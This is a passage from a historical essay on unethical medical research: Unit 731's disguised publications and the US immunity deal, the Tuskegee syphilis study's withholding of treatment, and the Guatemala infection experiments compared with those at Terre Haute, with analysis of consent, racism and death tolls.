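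Tsuchiya, drawing on Tsuneishi's earlier work, gives two reasons for thinking that the animals were people. The first is that 39.4°C is a normal temperature for an ape. This works only if "ape" here means monkey, since apes such as chimpanzees run at about the same temperature as humans, but Japanese commonly uses one word, *saru*, for both. Some monkeys do reach 39.4°C when healthy, so the figure is suspicious but not decisive. The second, stronger reason is that Kasahara and his colleagues wrote in another paper that these animals do not become feverish from the disease. Kasahara also admitted after the war that he and his colleagues had carried out deadly experiments. The claim is therefore well supported for this paper, but other papers would need a similar check.

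The disguise was meant to mislead readers, since the authors knew what they had done. The findings were valuable because they came from human beings. The authors may have expected other doctors to object, or they may have been keeping a military secret.

In other papers, researchers acknowledged that their subjects were human but disguised the circumstances. Hisato Yoshimura, who had studied frostbite at Pingfang, published three articles in English in a Japanese physiology journal in the early 1950s. He listed his subjects as laboratory workers, students, soldiers and labourers, and elsewhere mentioned about 100 "Chinese coolies", some schoolchildren and a baby first tested three days after birth. These descriptions gave readers no reason to think of a prison. An unpublished vaccine study by Kitano's group, found in China after the war, described its subjects as ten "volunteers" and three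 condemned men.

### The Khabarovsk trial and the surviving evidence

When the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in August 1945, the unit killed its remaining prisoners, burned the bodies and blew up the prison building. No prisoner is known to have survived, so there is no victim testimony like that of the women at Ravensbrück. Almost everything historians know comes from the perpetrators or from papers that the army failed to destroy.

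Soviet troops captured some of the staff. In December 1949 a military court in Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, tried 12 Japanese servicemen, including members of Unit 731, and sentenced them to between two and 25 years. All but one, who killed himself, were back in Japan by 1956. The judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers were all Soviet, and Tsuchiya says no foreign reporters attended. The United States dismissed the trial as communist propaganda.

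For decades, however, historians had few sources besides the trial records. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, quote a 1967 Japanese history of science that called those records the only available source for the unit's general development. Most early Japanese books combined them with personal recollections. Historians began to work systematically in American archives only in the 1980s, and what they found supports the trial evidence. Tsuchiya notes that a secret 1947 American report on weapons tests on prisoners matches what Japanese witnesses said at Khabarovsk. Because the report was American and secret, Soviet prosecutors could hardly have dictated its contents.

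In December 2025 China's National Archives Administration released more files that Russia had provided from the Soviet investigation. According to the state newspaper China Daily, they include interrogations of unit members, reports on their crimes and internal Soviet correspondence from 1939 to 1950. These files may add much detail, but they come from the same investigators as the trial record, so they do not independently confirm it.

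The records that Japan itself has released mainly concern staff. Johnson cites a 2018 report that the National Archives of Japan had released the names of 3,607 members of Unit 731. In May 2025 the archives opened the personnel rosters of Unit 1644, the sister unit in Nanjing. Historians can use these lists to work out where staff served, but not to identify the people who died.

Shimizu is among the last people able to describe Pingfang from memory. He arrived five months before the end of the war. In Michigan Public's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program* (2025), he recalled, at 95, a room of human organs in jars and the preserved body of a pregnant woman. He never saw a living *maruta* or witnessed an experiment. His job at the end was to collect burned bones in a bag. In 2024 he travelled to Harbin to apologise, and he has faced criticism in Japan for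 speaking out.

### How many died

The usual figure of about 3,000 deaths at the main site comes from Kawashima, who gave it at Khabarovsk for the five years to 1945. He also said that 400 to 600 prisoners arrived each year, or 2,000 to 3,000 over that period, so his death total is at the top of that range. But the figure leaves out everyone who died before 1940 or at another site.

Tsuneishi compiled a partial count from a 1947 report to the American occupation authorities and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took to Japan in July 1943. The specimens came from 850 people. These include 66 from an epidemic in the city of Changchun and 30 suicides, so 850 is not a count of deaths in experiments. It also omits the last two years of the war and the people killed in outdoor tests.

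*Human Experimentation at Unit 731*, by the campaigning group Pacific Atrocities Education, cites Harris's much higher estimate of 10,000 to 12,000 prisoner deaths. The missing early years cannot account for the difference, because even 600 deaths a year from the autumn of 1933 to the end of 1939 would add fewer than 4,000. Harris's figure can therefore be right only if several thousand prisoners died at other sites, where the records are thinner. All these estimates exclude deaths from the army's biological attacks on Chinese towns. CCTV+ puts those deaths at more than 300,000.

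### Immunity in return for data

Most of the senior staff escaped to Japan, which the United States occupied. In October 1945 the first American investigator, Murray Sanders, asked General Douglas MacArthur, the head of the occupation, to promise them immunity from prosecution if they handed over their research. They gave Sanders some of it but hid that it came from human subjects, so that first promise is weak evidence of how the Americans regarded the victims.

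The Americans learned of the human experiments in 1947, after the Soviet Union had asked to question Ishii. They could then have withdrawn the offer. Ishii asked for immunity in writing and, according to China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, said that much more information would follow. Officials in Tokyo and Washington discussed the problem repeatedly because the United States was prosecuting German doctors at Nuremberg for similar crimes. In August 1947 a committee of the State, War and Navy departments concluded that the data's value to national security would "far outweigh" the value of a prosecution.

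*The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed 2006) describes memoranda from that July in which MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, reported paying for information with cash, food, gifts and entertainment. Willoughby called the cost a "mere pittance". In December another investigator, Edwin Hill, wrote that American laboratories could not have obtained such information because of "scruples attached to human experimentation". Hill knew his colleagues would think these experiments wrong, and he counted that as a reason the results were a bargain.

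Scholars disagree about whether the data were worth having. Harris thought they were of minor significance at best. Johnson argues that the experiments were more rigorous and useful than historians have thought, but still considers the deal unjustified.

None of the American statements quoted here refers to the victims' race or nationality. However, in 1948 an American tribunal in Yokohama sentenced five people, including three university doctors, to death over the American airmen killed at Kyushu, though the authorities later reduced the sentences. The United States thus prosecuted doctors who had killed Americans while protecting doctors who had killed mostly Chinese people. But the Kyushu surgeons had no weapons research to offer, and as *Cultural context in medical ethics* points out, the Americans were also lenient towards various German scientists after the war. The wish to have the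 data and keep them from the Soviet Union is enough to explain the decision. Officials might still have found the bargain harder to accept if most of the dead had been American.

The secrecy extended to the judges trying Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo. When the story became widely known in 1981, the last surviving judge, Bert Röling, wrote that it was "a bitter experience" to learn that the American government had kept such crimes from the court.

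### The Japanese government and the Tokyo ruling

Michigan Public reports that the Japanese government has never apologised for Unit 731 and that it says it has found no evidence of experiments on Chinese prisoners. In 2006 a foreign ministry spokesman said that if such materials turned up, the government would accept them as "a solemn fact of history". The army made such evidence hard to find by burning most of its records, but the American reports and the surviving Japanese papers provide much of the evidence needed.

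In 1997, 180 Chinese people sued the Japanese government for an apology and compensation over biological attacks on their towns. In August 2002 the Tokyo District Court found that the Japanese military had waged biological warfare and, according to Michigan Public, that it had experimented on prisoners. Tsuchiya notes that the government had stayed silent on the biological warfare and had not contested the evidence. The court still dismissed the claim, ruling that individuals cannot sue a state for compensation for wartime suffering, and a higher court agreed in 2005.

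## The Tuskegee study and the belief in a different kind of patient

The men in the Tuskegee study came to the doctors willingly, not as prisoners, because they thought the doctors would treat them. In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began following 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". The doctors actually meant to leave the syphilis untreated and record its effects, and they continued until a news story exposed them in 1972. Reverby (2012), in *Ethical Failures and History Lessons*, gives slightly different totals for the four decades, 439 infected men and 185 others.

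Syphilis begins with sores, which heal by themselves. It then enters a latent stage, which can last for decades and during which the patient may feel well. Most people never get worse, but in a minority the infection eventually damages the heart, blood vessels or nervous system, and it can kill. The study was supposed to cover only men in the latent stage.

### A plan without treatment

The study of untreated syphilis grew out of a project to treat the disease. Around 1930 the Public Health Service and the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a charity, surveyed syphilis in six southern counties and looked at whether they could treat it on a large scale. Macon County had the highest rate, with 35 per cent of those examined infected. *Racism and Research*, by the historian Allan Brandt (1978), notes that the surveyors concluded that mass treatment would work among rural Black people. After the economy collapsed,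 nobody funded the treatment.

Taliaferro Clark, who ran the service's venereal disease division and had written the survey's report, returned to Macon County in 1932. He now described it as a "ready-made situation" for research. His doctors would find infected men aged 25 to 60, examine and X-ray them, and take spinal fluid to see whether the disease had reached the nervous system. The doctors would not treat the men. Clark expected the work to take six months, and nobody seems to have written a protocol.

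### "Almost a different disease"

Doctors had long claimed that race changed the course of syphilis. In *Syphilis in the Negro, as Differing from Syphilis in the White Race*, Powell told the Mississippi medical association in 1878 that Black patients rarely if ever developed the late symptoms that white patients had in their skin, bones and nerves. He admitted that he had found nothing in print on the subject and was relying on what colleagues told him.

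White doctors later treated this supposed resistance as evidence of inferiority, taking it to mean that Black people's brains were less developed (Crenner, 2012, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the Scientific Concept of Racial Nervous Resistance*). A small group of Black physicians and some other syphilis experts explained the apparent difference in other ways. But the study's scientific advisers preferred the racial theory and steered the early design towards testing it.

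One of those advisers was J. E. Moore, a leading specialist. He wrote in his 1933 textbook that treating latent syphilis cut the risk of progression, relapse or death from 25–30 per cent to about 5 per cent. He knew that an Oslo clinic had withheld treatment from almost 2,000 patients between 1890 and 1910, and that a follow-up of 473 of them suggested that as many as 70 per cent of people with syphilis go through life untroubled by it. He warned readers not to conclude from this that they could leave the disease untreated. Yet he told Clark that the Alabama study would be "of immense value", because syphilis in a Black patient was "in many respects almost a different disease". He considered the need for treatment settled, but his belief in a racial difference let him reopen the question for Black patients only.

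The belief in nervous resistance was a partial denial of capacity, since it implied that syphilis harmed Black patients less in one respect. But the doctors still thought the disease harmed them. Moore wrote in his textbook that Black patients were especially prone to late damage to the heart and bones. According to *Clearing the myths of time* (2005), an editorial in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, officers of the Public Health Service hoped to dispel the general belief that syphilis was "a disease of small consequence" to Black people. The officers must therefore have expected some of the subjects to become seriously ill.

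### Patients who would supposedly never seek treatment

The doctors justified watching this happen with a second belief, that these men would go untreated whatever anyone did. In 1906 a doctor named Thomas Murrell wrote that Black patients came for treatment when they had sores and again when they were in pain, but that nobody could persuade them they were ill in between. Clark thought much the same. He mentioned the shortage of doctors and the depressed economy in Macon County, but he also blamed low intelligence and promiscuity for what he called the "prevailing indifference" to treatment.

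Recruitment soon showed that he was wrong. Clark sent Raymond Vonderlehr to find subjects. When Vonderlehr invited only men over 25, none came, because they suspected an army draft, so he had to test women and younger men as well. Only 20 per cent of those tested had syphilis, and more of them than expected had already sought treatment. Those who came wanted drugs. Vonderlehr wrote to Clark that he had sent dozens of patients away without any, that this was making a bad impression, and that the experiment would probably collapse if the clinics stopped.

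He therefore gave most of the subjects mercury ointment, which did not work, and some of the younger ones a few doses of neoarsphenamine, the standard arsenic-based drug. The painful spinal tap came last, in case complaints about it put other men off. The letter inviting men to the tap described it as their "last chance for special free treatment".

A patient who is willing to start treatment may not finish it. Shweder (2004), in *Tuskegee re-examined*, reports that perhaps 85 per cent of patients, including white patients, gave up the arsenic drugs before the end of the course, which could last more than a year and had severe side effects. If they stopped because the treatment was dreadful, stopping was not evidence that Black patients were indifferent to their health.

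From 1933 the Public Health Service worked to keep treatment from the men. Vonderlehr met local Black doctors in 1934 and asked them not to treat the subjects. The service gave physicians in the county lists of the men's names and asked them to send the men back to the government doctors if they sought care. In the early 1940s it told the state health department to leave the men out when a mobile venereal disease clinic came to Tuskegee.

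The army was a bigger threat to the study, because it ordered infected recruits to start treatment at once. Vonderlehr and local health officials gave the draft board the names of 256 men under 45 and asked it to exempt them from this requirement, and the board agreed. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) confirms the arrangement from letters from 1941 and 1942. Brandt calls the prediction that the men would never be treated a self-fulfilling prophecy. The draft list supports this, because nobody would have needed to keep treatment from the men if they had really been indifferent to it.

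### Why this was not a "study in nature"

The researchers described their work as a study in nature, meaning that they were observing what would have happened anyway. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had distinguished such studies in 1865 from experiments, in which the scientist intervenes and changes the original condition.

Rothman (1982), in *Were Tuskegee & Willowbrook 'studies in nature'?*, adds an important condition, that the observer must be powerless to change the process. A doctor recording the course of an untreatable disease meets this condition, but the doctors in Macon County did not, because they had a recognised treatment and gave some of it to other people in the same county. In Rothman's view, they were observing the effects of severe social deprivation rather than the natural history of syphilis, since the disease went untreated there because the residents were poor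 and had few doctors. Rothman makes the same criticism of the Willowbrook researchers, who said that the children would have caught hepatitis anyway.

Brandt objects that even diagnosing the men changed the original conditions. This argument seems weaker, because a diagnosis the doctors conceal may change very little. The false offer of treatment changed much more, because a man who believes that a government doctor is already treating his "bad blood" has no reason to look for another doctor. In 1955, researchers on the study attributed the men's low use of penicillin to their stoicism and suspicion of medicine, and did not mention the obvious alternative that the men believed they were already being treated.

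In 1974 Charles Barnett, a doctor at Stanford, defended the study by saying that the Public Health Service had not contrived the lack of treatment and had merely taken advantage of it. This describes Clark's original plan fairly well, but not the study as it was carried out, because its staff gave doctors and a draft board lists of people to leave untreated.

### The decisions to continue

The study should have ended in 1933. Instead Vonderlehr proposed following the men for another five to ten years, and his colleagues decided that only autopsies could confirm what the disease had done. Oliver Wenger, another Public Health Service doctor, wrote, "We have no further interest in these patients until they die." He also warned that the men must not learn that free hospital care would mean an autopsy. The service gave the director of the Tuskegee Institute's hospital a government appointment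 so that patients would trust the hospital more. From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation in New York, paid about $50 towards each burial, a strong inducement in a community where funerals mattered a great deal.

The first report, read to the American Medical Association in 1936, already showed serious harm. Only 16 per cent of the infected men had no sign of illness, compared with 61 per cent of the uninfected. Ten years later the researchers reported that the proportion who had died was nearly twice as high among the infected men. In 1950 Wenger told a seminar that the doctors had "contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives". He concluded that the least they owed the dead was to make this "the best study possible", though the same facts could equally have led someone to conclude that the doctors owed treatment to the men who were still alive.

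The CDC says that penicillin, a much better drug, was the treatment of choice by 1943 and was becoming widely available. The advisory panel found that doctors were recommending it for late latent syphilis in the late 1940s, but that the public could not readily get it until 1952 or 1953. Even counting from 1953, the service went almost 20 years without offering it. In 1952 Vonderlehr wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had "not interfered too much with this project".

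In February 1969 a committee of five, nearly all of them doctors, met in Atlanta for three hours and ten minutes to decide whether to continue the study. They discussed the danger that penicillin could provoke a severe and possibly fatal reaction in men whose hearts or nerves were already damaged by syphilis. They also saw scientific value in continuing. "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it," said J. Lawton Smith, an ophthalmologist. One member argued repeatedly that they had a moral obligation to treat the men, but the others decided to continue the study and treat only those with signs of active disease. The following year an official in the venereal disease branch wrote that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", but he still recommended continuing it.

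Peter Buxtun, who traced patients' sexual contacts for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, ended the study. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* describes how he overheard a colleague talking about an Alabama man who had become insane from late syphilis. A doctor who had never heard of the study gave the man penicillin, which upset officials because the man was a research subject. Buxtun complained for years and eventually passed documents to a reporter. In July 1972, when seventy-four of the infected men were still alive, Jean Heller of the Associated Press published the story. Its first line called the men "human guinea pigs", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study revelation's legacy 50 years later* (2022).

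### The 1973 panel and Jay Katz

The government appointed an advisory panel of nine people, five of them Black. In October 1972 the panel advised stopping the study, and the government announced its end a month later. In 1973 the panel found that the study had been ethically unjustified from the start because there was no evidence that the men had given informed consent. It also found that the researchers should have offered penicillin by 1953 at the latest, and it called the long-term research scientifically unsound. But it said it was judging with hindsight, and that a properly designed study of untreated syphilis might have been justified before penicillin if the subjects had fully understood what they were agreeing to.

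Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, thought this too mild. In *Reservations about the Panel Report on Charge I*, he wrote that the researchers had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men and used them as "objects of research". He pointed out that the study continued during the Nuremberg trial, where American Medical Association representatives suggested that such research would be intolerable in the United States. Officials also did not review the study in 1966, when the head of the Public Health Service issued rules on ethical research. These failures make it hard to blame the study only on the standards of 1932.

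Brandt later complained that the panel had never consulted the researchers' early letters in the National Archives. The panel wrote that the men submitted "voluntarily", but the letters show that the doctors got them to cooperate by lying about treatment. His criticism of the majority is fair, but Katz reached the right conclusion without the letters.

In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit by the men and their families for $10 million, and President Bill Clinton formally apologised in 1997.

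### How many men died

Published death tolls range from seven to more than 100, partly because they count different things. The most familiar figures appear in *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), a *PLoS Medicine* article, which says that 28 men had died directly of syphilis and 100 had related complications by the end of the study.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
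| 1969 review, as reported by the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel | 7 | Deaths with syphilis as the primary cause |
| Reverby | At least 16, perhaps many more | Deaths attributable to syphilis |
| Katz | At least 40 | Men whose life expectancy fell markedly for lack of treatment |
| Brandt | At least 28, perhaps more than 100 | Deaths directly from advanced syphilitic damage |

Brandt's upper figure is based on a 1955 article co-written by John Cutler, who had earlier run the experiments in Guatemala. Cutler and his colleagues found that syphilis had killed slightly more than 30 per cent of the infected men they had autopsied. The same share of all 399 men would be about 120. That could be too high, because men who die early in such a study are probably more likely to have died of the disease than men who reach old age. The count of seven is also hard to accept, given the reports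 of 1936 and 1946. The true number is probably in between, and the records may never be enough to settle it.

The *PLoS Medicine* article adds that 40 wives had been infected and 19 children born with syphilis. These totals do not show how many of the infections would have been prevented by treatment in 1932. They are also probably incomplete because, as Reverby notes, the researchers did not trace wives, children and sexual partners.

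### Whether treatment would have helped

Some writers have defended the study, or at least questioned the usual account. Shweder sets out their case most fully, though he neither endorses nor rejects it. He relies heavily on a 1999 history by Thomas Benedek and Jonathon Erlen, who argue that the drugs of the 1930s were weak and toxic and that doctors badly needed to know how untreated syphilis developed. By the time penicillin was available, the men had been infected for at least 20 years. On this view, penicillin could not have repaired damaged hearts, and most of the survivors were no longer in much danger from the disease.

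Paul and Brookes (2015) reply in *The rationalization of unethical research* that such defences use incomplete or misread evidence and exaggerate the scientific uncertainty. Medical opinion at the time supports their reply. In 1932 the Public Health Service itself published a paper, co-written by Clark, that strongly recommended treating latent syphilis. The panel cites research from that year reporting a satisfactory outcome in 85 per cent of treated patients and 35 per cent of untreated ones. Neither figure came from a randomised trial, so the real benefit may have been smaller, but Clark had little basis for claiming that experts thought treatment useless.

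Shweder also suggests that a full course of treatment was never realistic in a poor rural county during the Depression. That may be true, but the service had promised the county health board that it would treat infected people outside the study, and Shweder himself reports that 178 infected men received between one and 15 injections. The doctors were therefore giving drugs to some patients and withholding them from others nearby.

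Shweder sensibly proposes comparing the subjects with similar men who had syphilis but were not in the study. The study's own comparison, with uninfected men, measures how much harm syphilis did rather than how much treatment would have prevented. Shweder adds that as the subjects grew old, their life expectancy compared well with that of uninfected men. This is weak evidence, because the men syphilis had already killed were no longer counted in the average.

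The risk of a reaction to penicillin was a better reason for caution. The American Conservative's *Where Was 'Bioethics' During Covid?* defends the 1969 committee for this reason, but also calls it fair to argue, as the historian James Jones did, that doctors should have weighed the risk for each man separately. The chance that penicillin might kill someone else was no reason for a man with a healthy heart to go without it.

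Many of the men eventually got treatment. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points to published tables of subjects who had received arsenic drugs or penicillin. By 1952 almost 30 per cent had received some penicillin, though only 7.5 per cent had received an adequate dose. Reverby found that when the Public Health Service traced men who had moved to northern cities, it did not tell doctors there, in its letters, to withhold treatment. Some men may have been cured because a new doctor gave them penicillin for something else. Reverby concludes that the researchers in fact studied under-treated syphilis and that their data were useless. The researchers had less control over treatment than is popularly believed, but this hardly helps defend the study, since the men generally found these drugs on their own and often very late.

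White also argues that "bad blood" was a normal way of telling a patient he had syphilis. He notes that in 1958 the men received certificates thanking them for 25 years in the "Tuskegee medical research study". He is partly right about "bad blood". The CDC says the term covered several ailments, but a 1943 textbook recommended it for some patients. The certificate showed the men that they had been part of some research, but not that the doctors had deliberately left them untreated.

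Katz considered the controversy over the drugs "beside the point", because the researchers never told the men what treatments existed or let them choose. Shweder replies that 400 men might have volunteered if the doctors had explained everything. The doctors could have found out by asking, but Vonderlehr evidently did not want to, since he told Clark that he wished to keep the main purpose of the work from the men.

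### Black institutions and Eunice Rivers

A racial explanation also has to account for the Black professionals who took part. Three Black-run institutions, the Tuskegee Institute and two local hospitals, coordinated the work in the county. Brandt is certain that the institute's head, R. R. Moton, and its hospital director, Eugene Dibble, understood and supported the study. Others did not understand it. Joshua Williams, an intern who helped take blood samples in 1932, later said he had thought the project was a service to local people.

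Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse, kept in touch with the men for almost the whole 40 years. She drove them to their examinations, gave them tonics and aspirin, and asked families to permit autopsies. Shweder notes that she went on supporting the study after others had condemned it as racist. Brandt thinks that she never fully understood its dangers. Reverby suggests that Black professionals cooperated partly because they had almost no other way of getting even simple care to the rural poor.

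Their involvement shows that a person could help run the study without despising its subjects, but it does not explain why Clark and Moore thought these particular men suitable for it. In their letters, Clark and Moore cited race when they explained why the men had syphilis, why they would not seek treatment and why results from Norway might not apply to them. Brandt goes further and says that the researchers undoubtedly saw the men as less than human. The letters are contemptuous, but to go ahead with the study Clark only had to believe that the men would never be treated.

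Poverty mattered too, and doctors had also left white patients untreated. The Oslo clinic did so for 20 years because its chief believed that mercury, the main remedy, was worthless. The clinic abandoned its study when a better drug became widely available in 1910. The comparison is imperfect because the new drug removed the chief's reason for withholding treatment. Clark's reason was that the men would not seek treatment, which a better drug did not change, and his successors still did not offer them penicillin.

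## The Guatemala experiments and a double standard of consent

In 1946, fourteen years into the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service sent a doctor, John Cutler, to Guatemala. He and his colleagues deliberately exposed more than 1,300 people there to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, a bacterial infection that causes genital ulcers. In 1943 and 1944, Cutler had tried to infect prisoners with gonorrhoea at the federal penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana. The same laboratory ran both projects, and many of the same officials supported them. The men in Indiana had volunteered in writing after hearing the risks, but no record shows that anyone in Guatemala agreed to take part.

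This case comes closest of the five to a controlled comparison, because it shows how one group of researchers behaved in two places only a few years apart. The public knew nothing of the Guatemalan work until 2010, when the historian Susan Reverby presented papers of Cutler's that she had found at the University of Pittsburgh. President Barack Obama apologised to Guatemala's president that October and ordered an inquiry. The main account is now *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues. The commission's staff reviewed more than 125,000 pages of records, but they had to rely heavily on Cutler's own reports, some of which he wrote years later and which contain errors.

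### Terre Haute

During the war, American servicemen were supposed to use a chemical treatment after sex to prevent gonorrhoea. They found it embarrassing and messy, and nobody had shown that it worked. In October 1942 a university researcher asked Joseph Earle Moore about deliberately infecting people to test alternatives. Moore, the specialist who had advised on the Tuskegee study, now chaired the government's wartime committee on venereal disease.

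Officials spent about five months deciding whether to allow this. A. N. Richards, who oversaw wartime medical research, insisted on volunteers who had been told the risks and had signed a statement. Thomas Parran, the surgeon general and head of the Public Health Service, also would support the work only if the subjects were volunteers. The draft consent form used the word "clap" as well as "gonorrhoea", described how doctors would apply the germ, and warned that modern treatment did not cure everyone.

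Moore's committee ruled out soldiers because the army wanted them for training and combat and could not keep them away from women for six months. It also ruled out psychiatric patients on principle. Moore wrote in 1943 that it was "clearly undesirable to subject to any experimental procedure persons incapable of providing voluntary consent". Cutler later used both soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala.

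The work at Terre Haute began in September 1943 under John Mahoney, who directed the Public Health Service's Venereal Disease Research Laboratory. Cutler worked on site. All 241 prisoners were at least 21, and each received $100, a certificate and a letter to the parole board. The doctors put bacteria into the end of the penis but could not infect the men reliably enough to test anything, and Mahoney ended the project in 1944. When he, Cutler and two colleagues published the results in January 1946, they wrote that every volunteer had needed to thoroughly understand the purpose and the possible risks.

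### Guatemala

Juan Funes, a Guatemalan doctor who had spent a year at Mahoney's laboratory, suggested moving the research to Guatemala. Sex work was legal there, prisoners could receive visits from sex workers, and Funes supervised the main clinic where the women had to report for examination. Researchers could therefore expose prisoners to infection through sex and then test a new preventive wash. A government review panel chaired by Moore, with Mahoney as a member, approved the plan in February 1946, and Parran gave the final approval.

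The panel approved a study of "human volunteers", so Moore did not vote for experiments on psychiatric patients, which Cutler proposed to Mahoney the following January. But two panel members, Mahoney and John Heller, watched some of the exposure experiments in April 1947. In June, Mahoney told Cutler that volunteers would be better than "the type which is being employed", so at least one panel member knew that the subjects were not volunteers.

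The original plan soon failed. Prisoners objected to repeated blood tests, and the infections seldom spread through sex. In the army, 138 exposures of 93 men to infected women produced only five cases of gonorrhoea. The researchers never tested the wash in the prison as planned, and relied increasingly on infecting people directly. They rubbed pus into soldiers' urethras and injected prisoners with syphilis. At the psychiatric hospital, they scraped men's penises with a needle before applying infectious material. They also injected syphilis through the back of the skull into the spinal fluid of seven women with epilepsy. Cutler later wrote that the shock might have helped the epilepsy. One of the women lost the use of her legs for more than two months.

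The doctors treated the sex workers mainly as a means of infecting other people. In one year, they inoculated one woman with gonorrhoea 11 times, and she had 105 sexual contacts while infected. At least one of the women was 16, below the legal age for sex work in Guatemala.

| | Terre Haute, 1943–44 | Guatemala, 1946–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Gonorrhoea | Syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid |
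| People exposed | 241 adult male prisoners | 1,308 people, mainly soldiers, psychiatric patients and prisoners |
| Information given | Purpose, procedure and risks, partly in everyday language | No explanation on record; doctors told psychiatric patients they were getting a new treatment |
| Consent | Written | None on record |
| Treatment | Doctors described it, and its side effects, in advance | Records show some treatment for 678 people |
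| Secrecy | Officials kept it quiet in the prisons, but the researchers published the results | Researchers hid it from subjects and the public, and never published the exposure results directly |

### How many people, and how many deaths

The Presidential Commission rebuilt the numbers from notebooks, reports and about 7,000 cards on individual subjects:

| Group | Exposed to a disease | Some treatment documented |
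|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 558 | 242 |
| Psychiatric patients | 486 | 328 |
| Prisoners | 219 | 92 |
| Sex workers | 6 | 0 |
| Group not recorded | 39 | 16 |
| Total | 1,308 | 678 |

Many of those exposed never caught anything, and the Commission did not try to work out how many did. It also classed penicillin given within 21 days of exposure to syphilis as prevention, not treatment. The figures therefore do not show that the researchers left 630 infected people without treatment. However, people counted as receiving "some treatment" could have received very little. In a separate review of Cutler's papers, the CDC (2010) found evidence of syphilis in 433 of the 497 inoculated people whose individual records it examined. Doctors had prescribed adequate penicillin for 331 of the 433, but the records confirm that only 85 finished the course.

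The researchers ran diagnostic tests on a larger group of 5,128 people, which overlaps with the first. It included 1,384 children from an orphanage, schools and rural towns. There is no evidence that the researchers infected any of the children, but they took blood from them and put a needle into the lower spine of 49 of those in the orphanage.

Cutler's records also mention 83 deaths. The Commission describes these as deaths "during the course of the experiments" and says their exact relationship to the procedures is unclear, so it is wrong to cite 83 as the number of people the experiments killed. Cutler blamed most of the deaths on tuberculosis, and he had chosen some patients who were already seriously ill. The CDC counted 71 deaths in the syphilis records and could not determine how they were related to the experiments either, though it noted that one person died of a prolonged seizure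 during penicillin treatment.

The researchers injected a psychiatric patient named Berta with syphilis in February 1948 and left her untreated for three months. On 23 August Cutler wrote that she appeared to be dying. That same day he put pus from a man with gonorrhoea into her eyes, urethra and rectum, and infected her with syphilis again. She died on 27 August. Nobody can now say whether the infections hastened her death, but this uncertainty does little to excuse the researchers, because Cutler continued to experiment on her when he expected her to die.

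### What the doctors wrote to one another

Soon after he arrived, Cutler reported advice from Joseph Spoto, a Public Health Service colleague already working in Guatemala. Spoto thought Cutler did not need to tell the "Indians" in the prison what the experiments were, because they were "only confused by explanations". Cutler added that he could pay the men much less than planned. When prisoners resisted giving blood, he called them "uneducated and superstitious". But their complaint was reasonable. They said the doctors kept taking blood and the prison did not feed them enough to replace it.

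Spoto denied that these men could understand an experiment, but not that they could suffer from one. Even if he had been right, their inability to understand would have been a reason to exclude them under Moore's 1943 rule. Spoto instead treated it as a reason to experiment on them without explanation.

In February 1947 the malaria researcher Robert Coatney wrote to Cutler that he had described the project to Parran, the surgeon general. According to Coatney, Parran got a merry twinkle in his eye and said, "you know, we couldn't do such an experiment in this country." They spoke on 14 February, the day before the first deliberate exposure and three months before the first inoculation at the psychiatric hospital. The remark shows that Parran knew the project depended on being abroad. He may have been thinking mainly of the plan to send infected sex workers into a prison, though, and the remark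 is not evidence that he knew what Cutler would later do to psychiatric patients.

The researchers' awareness of the ethical problem is clearest in the spring of 1947. In April Richard Arnold, Cutler's other supervisor, wrote that he was "more than a bit, leary" of using "the insane people", because they could not consent and did not know what was going on. He also worried that "some goody organization" might hear of it, and suggested leaving the location and the type of volunteer out of the report. Arnold understood the objection, but his advice was mostly about avoiding criticism.

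On 27 April the *New York Times* reported that penicillin given soon after exposure prevented syphilis in rabbits. Its science editor, Waldemar Kaempffert, wrote that finding out quickly whether this worked in humans would require injecting people with live syphilis germs, which was "ethically impossible". Cutler's team began doing that about two weeks later. Cutler mentioned the article to Mahoney and concluded, without arguing that Kaempffert was wrong, that as few people as possible should know about the work, and only people "who can be trusted not to talk". In June he asked to send the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, the international health body sponsoring the project, only "the barest summaries".

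Other researchers were less troubled. Harry Eagle, who had led the rabbit study, wanted to join the Guatemala project and was about to complain to Parran that Mahoney was keeping him out. Mahoney had told Cutler in 1946 that the work was attracting "rather wide and favorable attention". Many specialists evidently knew something about the project, so the secrecy was meant to keep it from people who might object.

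### Why the standard changed

The comparison with Terre Haute shows that the researchers knew what consent required. They also had recent reminders. In December 1946 the American Medical Association adopted Andrew Ivy's rule that subjects must volunteer, and in August 1947, when the experiments had more than a year to run, the judges at Nuremberg issued their code. But the comparison cannot isolate one reason for dropping the standard, because the two places differed in too many ways. In Guatemala the subjects were poorer, many were Indigenous, American courts and newspapers were far away, the war had ended and penicillin was available. Cutler wrote that the director of the psychiatric hospital, Carlos Salvado, had suggested using his patients because there was now "a certain and sure cure for syphilis". That might explain why the doctors were readier to infect people, but not why they failed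 to ask permission or left some patients untreated for months.

The letters show racial contempt, and Spoto's advice connects it directly to consent. Mahoney, too, wrote after his visit that he did not "think much of the natives". But race played a different part than at Tuskegee, where the research question came from a theory about Black patients. The Guatemala experiments were meant to find something that would protect American servicemen, so they made sense only if Guatemalan bodies responded much as American ones did. Cutler eventually reported that he had found no evidence of "racial immunity" to syphilis in Central American Indians.

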